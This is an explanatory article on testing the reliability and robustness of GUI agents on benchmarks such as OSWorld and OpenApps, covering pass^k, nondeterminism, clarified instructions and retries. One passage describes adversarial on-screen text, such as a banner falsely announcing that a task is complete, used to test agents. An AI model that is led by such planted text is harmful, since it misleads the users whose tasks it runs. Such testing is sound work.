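# Reliability and robustness testing of GUI agents: repeated runs, interface changes and timing

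## What a GUI agent test varies and what it measures

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons a person would use). Many authors call it a computer-use agent. The user types an instruction, such as a request to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI recommends one such model for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars.

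A firm that uses an agent to manage customer records will run much the same task hundreds of times, on software that the vendor occasionally redesigns and on machines that are sometimes slow. One success is weak evidence that the agent will keep succeeding under those conditions, so testers also measure reliability and robustness. Reliability is success on repeated runs of the same task under the same nominal conditions. Robustness is continued success when the interface or its timing changes but the correct outcome does not.

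### One run, from reset to verdict

A GUI agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the instruction and some record of the earlier steps. The model returns an action, such as a click or text to type. The program executes the action, the application responds, and the program takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it reaches a limit on steps or time.

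*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The computer is in some state, the agent sees only a screenshot of it, and each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. Both the incomplete view and the chance matter for testing. A screenshot can omit the fact that determines whether the task succeeded, such as whether a file was saved to disk. The same click in the same state can also lead to different screens, because an application may take half a second to open a menu one time and two seconds the next.

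A task is a starting state plus an instruction. A run is one attempt at a task, from a freshly reset starting state to a verdict. The reset matters because anything an agent leaves behind, such as a half-edited file, a changed setting or an open dialog box, could interfere with the next attempt or complete part of the task in advance. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) start every repeated run from a clean snapshot of the machine, with the same model, action limit and settings for generating the model's output.

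The harness is the program around the model. It supplies screenshots, executes actions and enforces the limits. Yang and colleagues also include the prompts, the memory of earlier steps, and the routines for checking work and recovering from mistakes. An oracle is the rule, script or judge that decides whether a run succeeded. If the oracle is wrong, every figure computed from its verdicts is also wrong to some degree.

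### OSWorld and the scores agents reach on it

Most of the repeated-run evidence comes from one desktop benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 369 tasks on real operating systems, using ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start for network reasons, so the official rules let testers leave them out, and most published results use the other 361. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten people worked through about 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed, vague instructions and checking scripts that rejected correct work.

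Each task comes with a configuration file that sets up the machine and a script that inspects the machine afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark task by task, stresses that the script checks only the final state, so an agent that gets there by an unusual route receives full credit. The tasks are mostly short. One task of median length, which takes six actions, is to fill the background layer of an image with green while leaving the object layer alone. About 8% of tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes those by reporting that they cannot be done.

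When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Agents have since passed that human figure, although the comparison is loose because the maintainers have repaired so many tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2%, but that system can run code as well as click. The best result without code or other extra channels is 86.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it is a better measure of how well an agent operates a screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that in a further 30% scripts can replace much of the clicking.

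Nine of the top ten entries in that table come from a single run of the benchmark. Their standard deviation is listed as 0.0 only because there was one run. The scores show that agents can do most of these tasks, but not whether an agent that completed a particular task once would do so again.

The maintainers have also built a much harder successor. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an average task takes more than 250 agent steps, against fewer than 30 in the original, and Epoch AI puts the median task at roughly 1.6 hours of work for a skilled person. Scripts check many weighted points in each of the 108 tasks, so an agent can earn partial credit. In the June 2026 paper, the best agent had an average partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Steel.dev, a company that collects these results, lists a best full-completion rate of 32.0%.

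Newer models score far higher on partial credit. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 89.3% for that model on version 2.1, using only the tasks that run without internet access. That figure and the 86.0% above can't be compared as pass rates. Steel.dev also warns that successive releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. Partial scores are also a problem for repeated runs, because the standard measures need a yes-or-no verdict.

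Each of these percentages is a score for a model and a harness together. In the August table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Yang and colleagues edited only the harness around the model Qwen3-VL-32B, and its average score on the 361 tasks rose from 38.61% to 50.94%. A tester who upgrades the harness between two sets of runs is testing a different system, even if the model's name is the same.

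### What each test holds fixed

In a reliability test, the tester repeats each task and holds fixed everything they can control: the instruction, the starting state, the application, the model, the harness and all their settings. The conditions are still only nominally the same, because most models pick their output partly at random and the machine's timing varies slightly between runs. The tester then computes the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in every run. A task that succeeds in some runs and fails in others is called a flip. Yang and colleagues ran the 361 tasks three times with each of six models. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks received both a zero and a positive score.

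Authors use "reliability" in different senses, and some compute it over runs in which the screen's appearance also changes.

A robustness test deliberately changes the interface or its timing while keeping the instruction, model, harness and correct outcome the same. This change is called a perturbation. The tester computes the loss, which is the success rate before the change minus the success rate after it.

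That loss counts against the agent only if the perturbation is fair, meaning that a person can still do the task and the correct outcome is the same as before. Moving the Save button to the other side of the window meets both conditions. Removing a program's export function breaks the first if the task was to export a file. Adding a cheaper flight to a travel site breaks the second if the task was to book the cheapest one, since the right answer is now a different flight. Changes to stored content therefore need more care than changes to colour or layout. For example, adding twenty contacts to an address book is harmless unless one of them has the same name as the person the agent is supposed to call.

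Unplanned changes to websites can make a test unfair. XLANG Lab found that speedtest.net had removed the CSV export that one OSWorld task relied on, which turned it into a different task. A site change can also break the checking script. Epoch AI describes a task, finding a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, whose script looks for page elements at exact positions in the site's code. A redesign could leave the task easy for a person and still make every run fail. Testers therefore have to confirm that the script works on the changed interface before attributing failures to the agent.

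The limits in the harness need the same attention. An extra dialog box that adds one click hardly matters when the limit is 100 steps. If the limit is 15, that click may make a slow but correct agent run out of steps, and the failure is then due to the limit as much as to the dialog.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues credit pass@k to Chen and colleagues (2021) and pass^k to Yao and colleagues (2024).

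Suppose a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For that task, with k no larger than n, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula calculates the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures and subtracts it from one. The second calculates the fraction that contain only successes. With k = 1, both equal c/n, the ordinary success rate. Averaging either formula's result over all tasks gives the benchmark figure.

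If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Pass@5 is 1, because there are only two failures and every group of five therefore includes at least one success. Computing pass^5 as 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but this method gives answers that are too high on average, because 0.8 is only an estimate of the agent's true success rate on the task. The counting formula is correct on average. If the true rate is 0.8 on many tasks, some will show ten successes and others six, and the counted values will average 0.33, which is the correct value for that true rate.

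Two imaginary agents show why both measures are needed. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every run of every task, and its runs are independent. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Agents A and B look the same on a leaderboard that reports one run. Agent A's score on 361 tasks would vary by about two percentage points from one full run to the next, and agent B's would not change, but a single run cannot show even this difference. Running each task five times distinguishes the two agents completely.

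Which agent is better depends on the work. If someone can easily check each result and discard the failures, agent A is more useful, since a few retries will finish nearly any task. If every run has consequences, as when the agent sends an email or pays an invoice, agent A is a poor choice because it fails at least once in five runs on two tasks out of three. Agent B also fails, but always on the same tasks, so its owner can learn which ones not to give it.

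Real agents fall between types A and B. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S3, an open harness, running OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore never solved about 22% of the tasks and solved the remaining 42% in only some runs. Yutori lists a ten-run average of 62.6% for the same combination. With that average, a type A agent would solve about 1% of tasks in all ten runs, and a type B agent would solve 62.6%.

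The 42% is consistent with the much smaller shares of flips that Yang and colleagues found, because they made only three runs per task and more runs give a rare failure more chances to appear. If an agent succeeds at a task 95% of the time, about 14% of three-run tests and about 40% of ten-run tests will include at least one failure. A share of flips therefore means little without the number of runs, as does a pass^k score without the value of k.

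Product announcements have begun to include measures of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's figure that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, its model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This is a pass^5 score, although the test does not involve operating a screen.

### Measuring loss under perturbation

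Let S₀ be the success rate on the original interface and S₁ the success rate on the perturbed one. The absolute loss is S₀ − S₁, in percentage points. The relative loss is (S₀ − S₁)/S₀, the absolute loss as a share of the original success rate.

Absolute and relative loss can rank agents differently. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 40% to 22% both lose 18 points, but the relative loss is 20% for the first and 45% for the second. Relative loss is the fairer comparison between strong and weak agents, but it becomes erratic when S₀ is small. On 361 tasks, a fall from 4% to 2% is a 50% relative loss but involves only about seven tasks. Reporting S₀ and S₁ lets readers compute either measure.

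The size of the loss also depends on which measure goes into the formula. Suppose a new layout lowers an agent's success rate from 0.90 to 0.81 on every task. The relative loss in single-run success is 10%, while pass^5 drops from 0.59 to 0.35, a relative loss of 41%. Both figures correctly describe the same change, so a vendor or a critic could report whichever suits their case.

A robustness test needs repeated runs on both interfaces, because chance alone can look like an effect of the change. Suppose a new colour scheme makes no difference to agent A, and every task is run once before the change and once after. The agent will succeed before and fail after on 16% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse on another 16%. With 361 tasks, the change will appear to have broken nearly 60. The average loss would still be near zero, but anyone who looked for causes in the list of newly failing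 tasks would be trying to explain random variation.

### Flaky tests, and why agents are different

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code under the same conditions. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) define a flaky test as one that passes at least once but fewer than n times in n executions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the same condition for a task that an agent solves inconsistently.

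Developers normally take a failed test as a sign of a defect in the program, but a flaky test may fail when there is no defect, so people waste time on the failure or stop trusting the tests. Berndt and colleagues cite Google's report that flaky tests caused 3.5% of the runs of its automated testing pipeline to fail. The causes they list are mostly mundane. The most common, behind 72 of the 115 flaky tests in their sample, was relying on results being in a fixed order that the database doesn't guarantee. A test may also fail because its time limit is too short or because an earlier test left files behind.

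Testers of ordinary software usually assume that a program behaves the same way each time if the test and its surroundings are in order. So when results vary, they find and remove the source of the variation or discard the test. Berndt and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers ran newly generated tests five times and filtered out the flaky ones before any developer saw them.

That assumption doesn't hold for a GUI agent, because the agent's own behavior can vary between runs. The model may choose a menu on one run and a keyboard shortcut on the next, and only one of the two may work, so a flip can be a true finding about the agent. Discarding every flipping task would raise the measured reliability of all the agents in a benchmark without improving any of them. For the Agent S3 runs above, it would also remove about 42% of the benchmark.

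Ordinary flakiness also contributes to the variation between an agent's runs. One OSWorld task asks the agent to paste an image at the cursor, which the setup script positions by pressing the down key eight times in LibreOffice Writer. XLANG Lab found that the script could run before Writer had finished loading, so the task began from the wrong state and an agent could fail without making a mistake. To estimate how much of the variation comes from sources other than the agent, a tester can record one successful sequence of actions and replay it several times without the model, resetting the environment the same way each time. If the replay sometimes fails, the cause lies in the application, the setup or the oracle.

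## Running the same task again on OSWorld

Replaying a recorded run can show that something outside the agent varies, but not why an agent solves a task in one run and fails it in the next. To find out why, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed suspected causes one at a time and reran the OSWorld tasks. They started from the gap described above between Agent S3's pass@10 of about 78% and its pass^10 of about 36%.

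Randomness, ambiguous instructions and varying plans may explain why an agent succeeds at a task in one run and fails in another. Randomness comes from both the way the model picks its output and the computer it operates. An instruction is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings and the checking script accepts only one. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to all future documents. Even with a clear instruction, an agent may choose a sound method in one run and a fragile one in the next.

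Most experiments used GPT-5 in Agent S3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They ran each task three times in each setting and measured reliability as pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. With the original instructions, pass^3 was 0.612 for Claude, 0.454 for GPT-5 and 0.357 for Kimi. Their average success rates in a single run were 0.702, 0.576 and 0.508, respectively.

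### Comparing two settings task by task

Suppose pass^3 rises from 0.40 to 0.43 after some change, a net gain of 11 of the 361 tasks. The set of tasks that the agent always solves could have gained 11 and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 49. The second pattern looks much more like chance, but pass^3 is the same in both cases. The researchers therefore compared each task with itself across settings, using two standard tests for paired data.

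McNemar's test looks only at tasks that moved into or out of the always-solved group. Let b be the number that became always solved and c the number that ceased to be. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the change made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If a change adds 12 tasks to the group and removes 2, the statistic is 10²/14, or 7.1, which is significant. If it adds 30 and removes 20, the net gain is still ten tasks, but the statistic is 10²/50, or 2.0, which chance could reasonably explain.

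The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts a task that goes from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test ignores. The tester subtracts the old number of successes from the new for each task, drops the tasks with no difference, and ranks the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Tied tasks share the average of their ranks. The statistic W is the sum of the ranks of the tasks that improved.

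For instance, suppose five tasks change by +1, +1, +1, −1 and +2. The four changes of size one share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average, 2.5, and the change of two gets rank 5. W is then 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 12.5 out of a possible 15. If there were no real effect, W would average 7.5. Five tasks are too few to support a conclusion, but the same imbalance over hundreds of tasks would be convincing.

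The paper's four main comparisons contain 48 such tests. At the 5% level, two or three of them would look significant even if no intervention had any effect, so a single marginal result is weak evidence of an effect.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

An obvious way to remove randomness is to stop the model from choosing its output at random. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

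probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens. The leading token has a probability of 0.45 at temperature 2, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score.

Even then, the same input often gives different outputs on commercial model services, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the lab names changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main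 cause. The number and type of graphics processors also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. The difference has no effect when one token is much more likely than the rest.

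Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such split in a coding agent. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to the Django web framework. At the 94th token, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

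Their larger experiment ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature 0, the median point where one agent's runs first differed moved from token 5 to token 56, still very early in the work. Benchmark scores still varied at temperature 0, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. In another programming test, *WatchPoint* (2026), the verdict changed on 113 of 980 tasks between two runs at temperature 0.

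Batch-invariant inference removes the rounding problem by making the result for one request independent of the others in its batch, but it slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the group's own serving software. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed deterministic treatment cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. The method also requires control of the server, so testers can't use it with most commercial models.

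### Removing the model's randomness on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore used three smaller open models for this experiment. They ran each model first with ordinary random sampling, then at temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, and finally with the same deterministic sampling and a fixed plan. The model wrote this plan, a list of steps, from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent received the same plan in every run.

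| pass^3 | Random sampling | Temperature 0, batch-invariant | Same, with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

With deterministic sampling, the number of tasks solved in every run had a net fall of 20 for Qwen and net rises of 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS. All three changes were significant. Average success in a single run moved in the same direction for each model, from 0.329 to 0.293 for Qwen and from 0.226 to 0.259 for OpenCUA, so part of the change is in how well the models do the tasks, not just how consistently. The effect also depended on the model in the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, where one agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, while another hardly changed.

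None of the three models became fully consistent. If every task had ended the same way in all three runs, pass^3 would equal the single-run average. For Qwen at temperature 0, pass^3 was 0.166 and the single-run average was 0.293. A task whose outcome flips between runs has at most two successes in three, so this gap means at least 19% of Qwen's tasks still flipped. The same arithmetic gives at least 12% for OpenCUA and 13% for UI-TARS.

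The remaining variation most likely comes from differences on the screen. Deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for the same input, and a desktop rarely looks exactly the same twice. Yang and colleagues compared the first screenshots taken after clean resets one minute apart and found that the clock already differed. Tray icons, cursor animation, notifications, web content and text smoothing can also differ. During a run, a slow-loading page, a leftover selection or a change in keyboard focus can alter the effect of the same click. In one example from Yang and colleagues, two runs shared the first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite verdicts.

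Using the same plan in every run didn't solve the problem either. Qwen returned to its original level, OpenCUA kept its gain, and UI-TARS lost most of its gain. The paper reports that with a fixed plan, UI-TARS had a significant net gain of 14 tasks solved in every run, but its pass^3 scores imply a gain of only about six, so that result is doubtful. A plan based on one screenshot can also be wrong, and reusing a wrong plan makes the agent fail more consistently.

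### Changing the desktop's appearance

If small differences on the screen can redirect an agent, larger ones might disrupt it more. The same researchers prepared two altered versions of the Ubuntu desktop without changing the applications or tasks. One had a double-size cursor, different icons, the dock (the bar of application icons) at the bottom instead of the left, and the clock set to Tokyo time. The other had a smaller cursor, another icon set, the dock on the right, the clock set to London time, and new wallpaper.

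They compared three runs on the ordinary desktop with a second group of three, which combined the first of those runs with one run on each of the two altered desktops. Claude's pass^3 was 0.612 in the first group and 0.557 in the second, a significant net loss of 20 tasks solved in all three runs. GPT-5 fell from 0.454 to 0.416 and Kimi from 0.357 to 0.355, but neither drop was significant.

Since both groups share one run, all of Claude's loss comes from the two altered desktops. Its average success rate on them was about four points lower than in the two ordinary runs they replaced. GPT-5's loss is harder to interpret. The paired count shows a net loss of ten tasks, while the pass^3 scores imply about 14. A similar mismatch of about four tasks appears in each comparison with GPT-5's original baseline. Even a net loss of ten could be chance, though it would fall short of significance only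 if at least 28 tasks changed outcome, with nine or more of them improving.

Kimi's average single-run success rose slightly, from 0.508 to 0.516, which is some evidence that Kimi tolerates these particular changes. The researchers suggest that it was already so inconsistent that further changes could do little harm, but it had solved about 129 tasks in all three ordinary runs and could have failed on many of those.

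The experiment can't show which change hurt Claude, because the researchers altered several things at once. Moving the dock moves things the agent may need to click, so it could matter more than changing the wallpaper. Changing the time zone could affect any task that involves "today" or "tomorrow", because Tokyo is 16 or 17 hours ahead of Los Angeles, the default setting, so the two desktops often show different dates.

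### Clearer instructions

Rewriting the instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5. GPT-5 rewrote each task's instruction using the original wording, the first screenshot, the task's configuration and the code of the checking script. It was asked to add only the details that the script checked and the instruction left out, and to keep the wording like a person's request.

The researchers then ran GPT-5 and Claude three times on both versions of every task. Where the results differed sharply, they reviewed the runs and corrected the wording by hand, changing 25 of the 361 instructions. The rewrites had made 20 of these tasks impossible and five trivial. One rewrite was an instruction to darken an image that the user wanted brighter, because the checking function had a misleading name. Another included the address of the web page that the agent was supposed to find.

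The table gives pass^3 for the original and clarified instructions, along with the retry and plan experiments discussed below.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Original, retries after "failed" | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Original, retries with specific feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
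| Clarified, plan from earlier runs | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.435 |
| Clarified, revised plan | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |

With clarification, GPT-5 gained 12 points, Claude gained six and Kimi gained two and a half. Kimi's net gain of nine tasks solved in every run wasn't significant, although its success counts rose significantly.

For GPT-5 and Kimi, most of this improvement comes from better single-run performance. GPT-5's average success in one run rose by 10.5 points, while the gap between that average and pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. Kimi's gap widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Only Claude became clearly steadier by this measure, as its gap fell from 9.0 to 5.8. An agent that always chooses the unintended reading of an ambiguous instruction fails consistently, so a clearer instruction can make it more reliable without removing any variation between runs.

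Some rewrites made the task easier as well as clearer. One task asks the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using Google Scholar. The new version gave the address of LeCun's profile, listed the six columns to fill in and explained how to choose the paper and its PDF link. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%, but part of the improvement must come from sparing the agent a web search that could end in a login page or a CAPTCHA.

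Another task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the script wrongly accepts a document only if it holds exactly three items. When the instruction was rewritten to ask for three addresses, the agents went from no successes in three runs to three successes, though this change would not help a user who wanted five addresses.

The 12-point gain therefore comes from having someone who has read the checking script revise the instruction to match it. People at work have no such script. They could still benefit from naming the file, format and location they want, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

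### Retries and plans from earlier runs

A user can also clarify an instruction after the agent gets it wrong. In the retry experiments, the harness checked the result whenever the agent finished and allowed up to five further attempts. In one version, the agent was told only that it had failed. In the other, a language model played the user and wrote two to four sentences about the mistake, based on what the script expected and what the agent had produced.

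Retrying with specific feedback produced the highest pass^3 for Claude and Kimi and nearly the highest for GPT-5. Kimi's score rose from 0.357 to 0.634, a net gain of 100 tasks solved in all three runs. Compared with plain retries, which gave the agents extra attempts without feedback, specific feedback added 14 points for Kimi, eight for GPT-5 and four for Claude. A single attempt with a clarified instruction scored slightly higher than plain retries for GPT-5 and Claude, but much lower for Kimi.

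In the font task, GPT-5 first changed the default in the open document. The simulated user replied that LibreOffice's global default was still unchanged, and GPT-5 then found the right menu. When Kimi was asked to add a "note" to a slide, it added a comment and was then told in feedback that the user meant speaker notes.

In a third example, Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", and it turned off the setting that controls dimming. The script checked a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle, and Claude passed only after the simulated user named that setting. Here the retry score rewards matching the script over following the literal instruction.

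The retry figures also depend on knowing after each attempt whether the agent succeeded. An office worker who can spot a wrong font at a glance more or less knows this, but someone who would need an hour to check a spreadsheet doesn't.

To test the effect of varying plans, the researchers started from the clarified instructions and compared successful and failed runs of the same task. A language model described what had worked and what hadn't, then wrote a plan for the next round. After another set of runs, it revised the plan. The researchers used the script's verdicts to label the earlier runs, so this method also relied on information a user might lack.

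GPT-5 improved from 0.576 to 0.618 with the first plans and to 0.651 with the revised ones. Kimi rose from 0.382 to 0.435 and then fell to 0.424, while Claude fell from 0.673 to 0.632 and then rose to 0.662. With the first plans, GPT-5 had a net gain of 15 always-solved tasks and Claude had a net loss of 15, but only Claude's change is significant under McNemar's test. The test compares the net change with the number of tasks that switched in either direction, which its formula implies was at least 59 for GPT-5 and at most 57 for Claude.

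The researchers guess that Claude often solves tasks by writing code, which can change files without changing the screen. The model that reviews the runs works from descriptions of the screen, so it may miss those changes and give incomplete advice.

Claude's loss is hard to interpret because tasks that an agent had solved in every earlier run got no plan. If those earlier runs are also the baseline, as seems to be the case, then the tasks that dropped out of the always-solved group did so by chance. Chance should also have moved about as many tasks into the group. Fewer moved in, so the plans probably hurt Claude on tasks it had solved only some of the time.

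In these experiments, results still varied a good deal with deterministic sampling, and GPT-5 gained more from instructions that matched the evaluation check than from the plans added afterwards. The experiments don't show how much of the unreliability comes from randomness, wording or plans, because the researchers tested deterministic sampling only on small models and clarification only on large ones, and began the plan experiment with instructions they had already clarified.

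### What three runs miss

In their own three-run tests, Yang and colleagues set aside runs in which the machine failed to start, a screenshot was missing or the checking script crashed, and repeated them under rules fixed in advance. Otherwise, these faults would have counted as inconsistency in the agent.

Of the six models, Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest share of flips, at 20.4%, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B at 16.6% and OpenCUA-72B at 15.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 flipped on 12.7% and 12.4%. OpenCUA-32B had the lowest share, at 11.8%, but its average score was only 30.7%. A weak agent can flip rarely because it fails many tasks every time, so a low share of flips isn't by itself a sign of quality.

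GPT-5's 12.4% is lower than in the results of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, whose original-instruction scores imply that GPT-5 flipped on at least 18% of tasks over three runs. Both groups used Agent S3, but Yang's group stopped each run after 15 steps and counted any partial credit as a positive score, which may explain some of the difference.

Running the benchmark three times instead of once makes the average more precise but triples the cost. The standard error is roughly how far a measured average typically is from the average over endless runs. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it fell from 1.61 points with one run to 0.93 with three, as expected from dividing by the square root of three.

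Yang's group also tested how the number of runs per task affected their automatic method for improving the harness. With one run per task, the resulting harness scored 43.1%. With three it scored 50.9%, and with five, 49.7%. When a task is run only once and fails, the method has no successful attempt to compare it with. Five runs exposed more mixed results than three but didn't lead to a better harness.

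An agent can get the same average score in two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual interface elements, GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks. Yet about 48 of the tasks (17.3%) had a different result in the second run, half changing from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. These changes were most common on harder tasks and on those that involved dragging or sliders.

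Three runs of a single task provide very little information about how reliably an agent solves it. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the tester will then record the task as always solved. It will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time. Even an agent that solves the task 50% of the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 74%.

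The list of always-solved tasks is therefore unstable. If the tester runs the 90% task three more times with nothing changed, it has a 40% chance of moving onto or off the list. McNemar's test can account for this because chance moves tasks in both directions.

Newer agents appear to be much steadier on these tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. The agent fully solved 40 tasks in all five runs, four tasks in four runs and one task in one run, and never fully solved the other five. Those counts give a pass^3 of 0.83, compared with 0.454 for GPT-5 and 0.612 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full set of 361 tasks.

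The comparison is loose because the 50 tasks may be easier than the rest and the harness is different. In this sample, 10% of the tasks flipped, but with so few tasks the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Still, of the tasks GPT-6 Astra failed at least once, it failed half every time, and those failures are more predictable.

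## Changing an app's appearance and stored content

The repeated runs described so far mostly did not change the apps. On real machines, the same calendar may have a dark theme on one computer, German labels on another and hundreds of extra events on a third. An app version is one fixed combination of an app's appearance and stored content. An agent that performs consistently on one version may fail on another.

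*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this with six small apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. Each app reads its colours, fonts, labels and data from text files, so a researcher can make a new version by editing a file.

The group, most of them at Meta, compared eight versions of the six apps, applying each change to all six at once. Besides the default, three versions changed the appearance: a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read handwriting font. The other four changed the content: German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner announcing that the task is complete. The last two resemble the pop-ups and misleading labels in the next section.

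Each of the fifteen tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, takes only a few steps. A run succeeds only if the app's entire stored state matches the target, so an agent that adds the milk but deletes another item fails. The researchers tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, UI-TARS and Kimi-VL, a small open model. Most received a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the buttons and fields on a page. UI-TARS received only screenshots.

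They ran each task on each version with three random seeds, numbers that fix a run's random choices. Fifteen tasks, eight versions and seven agents would make 2,520 runs. The actual total was over 10,000, presumably because tasks came in several wordings and they also ran side experiments.

### Which versions hurt which agents

The table gives average success over all fifteen tasks for five of the models.

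| | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (handwriting font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (handwriting font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

No version was hard for every agent. Claude did best in the German version, which was one of Kimi-VL's two worst, and Qwen2.5-VL did best in the version with deliberately misleading descriptions.

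Ullrich and colleagues give a much wider range for Kimi-VL, from 63% to 4%. They left out every task that an agent never solved in any version, which seems to have removed about half of the fifteen tasks for Kimi-VL. This makes sense for measuring how much the version matters on tasks the agent can do, but it more than doubles the range, from 27 percentage points to 59, while hardly changing the ratio of best to worst. Over all fifteen tasks, Kimi-VL's success rate in its best version would be about half of the reported 63%.

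Success rates varied more on single tasks. The researchers say that Claude's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%. Their detailed results show that the task was forwarding a message and that the full range was 20% to 100%, because Claude succeeded every time in the version with long descriptions.

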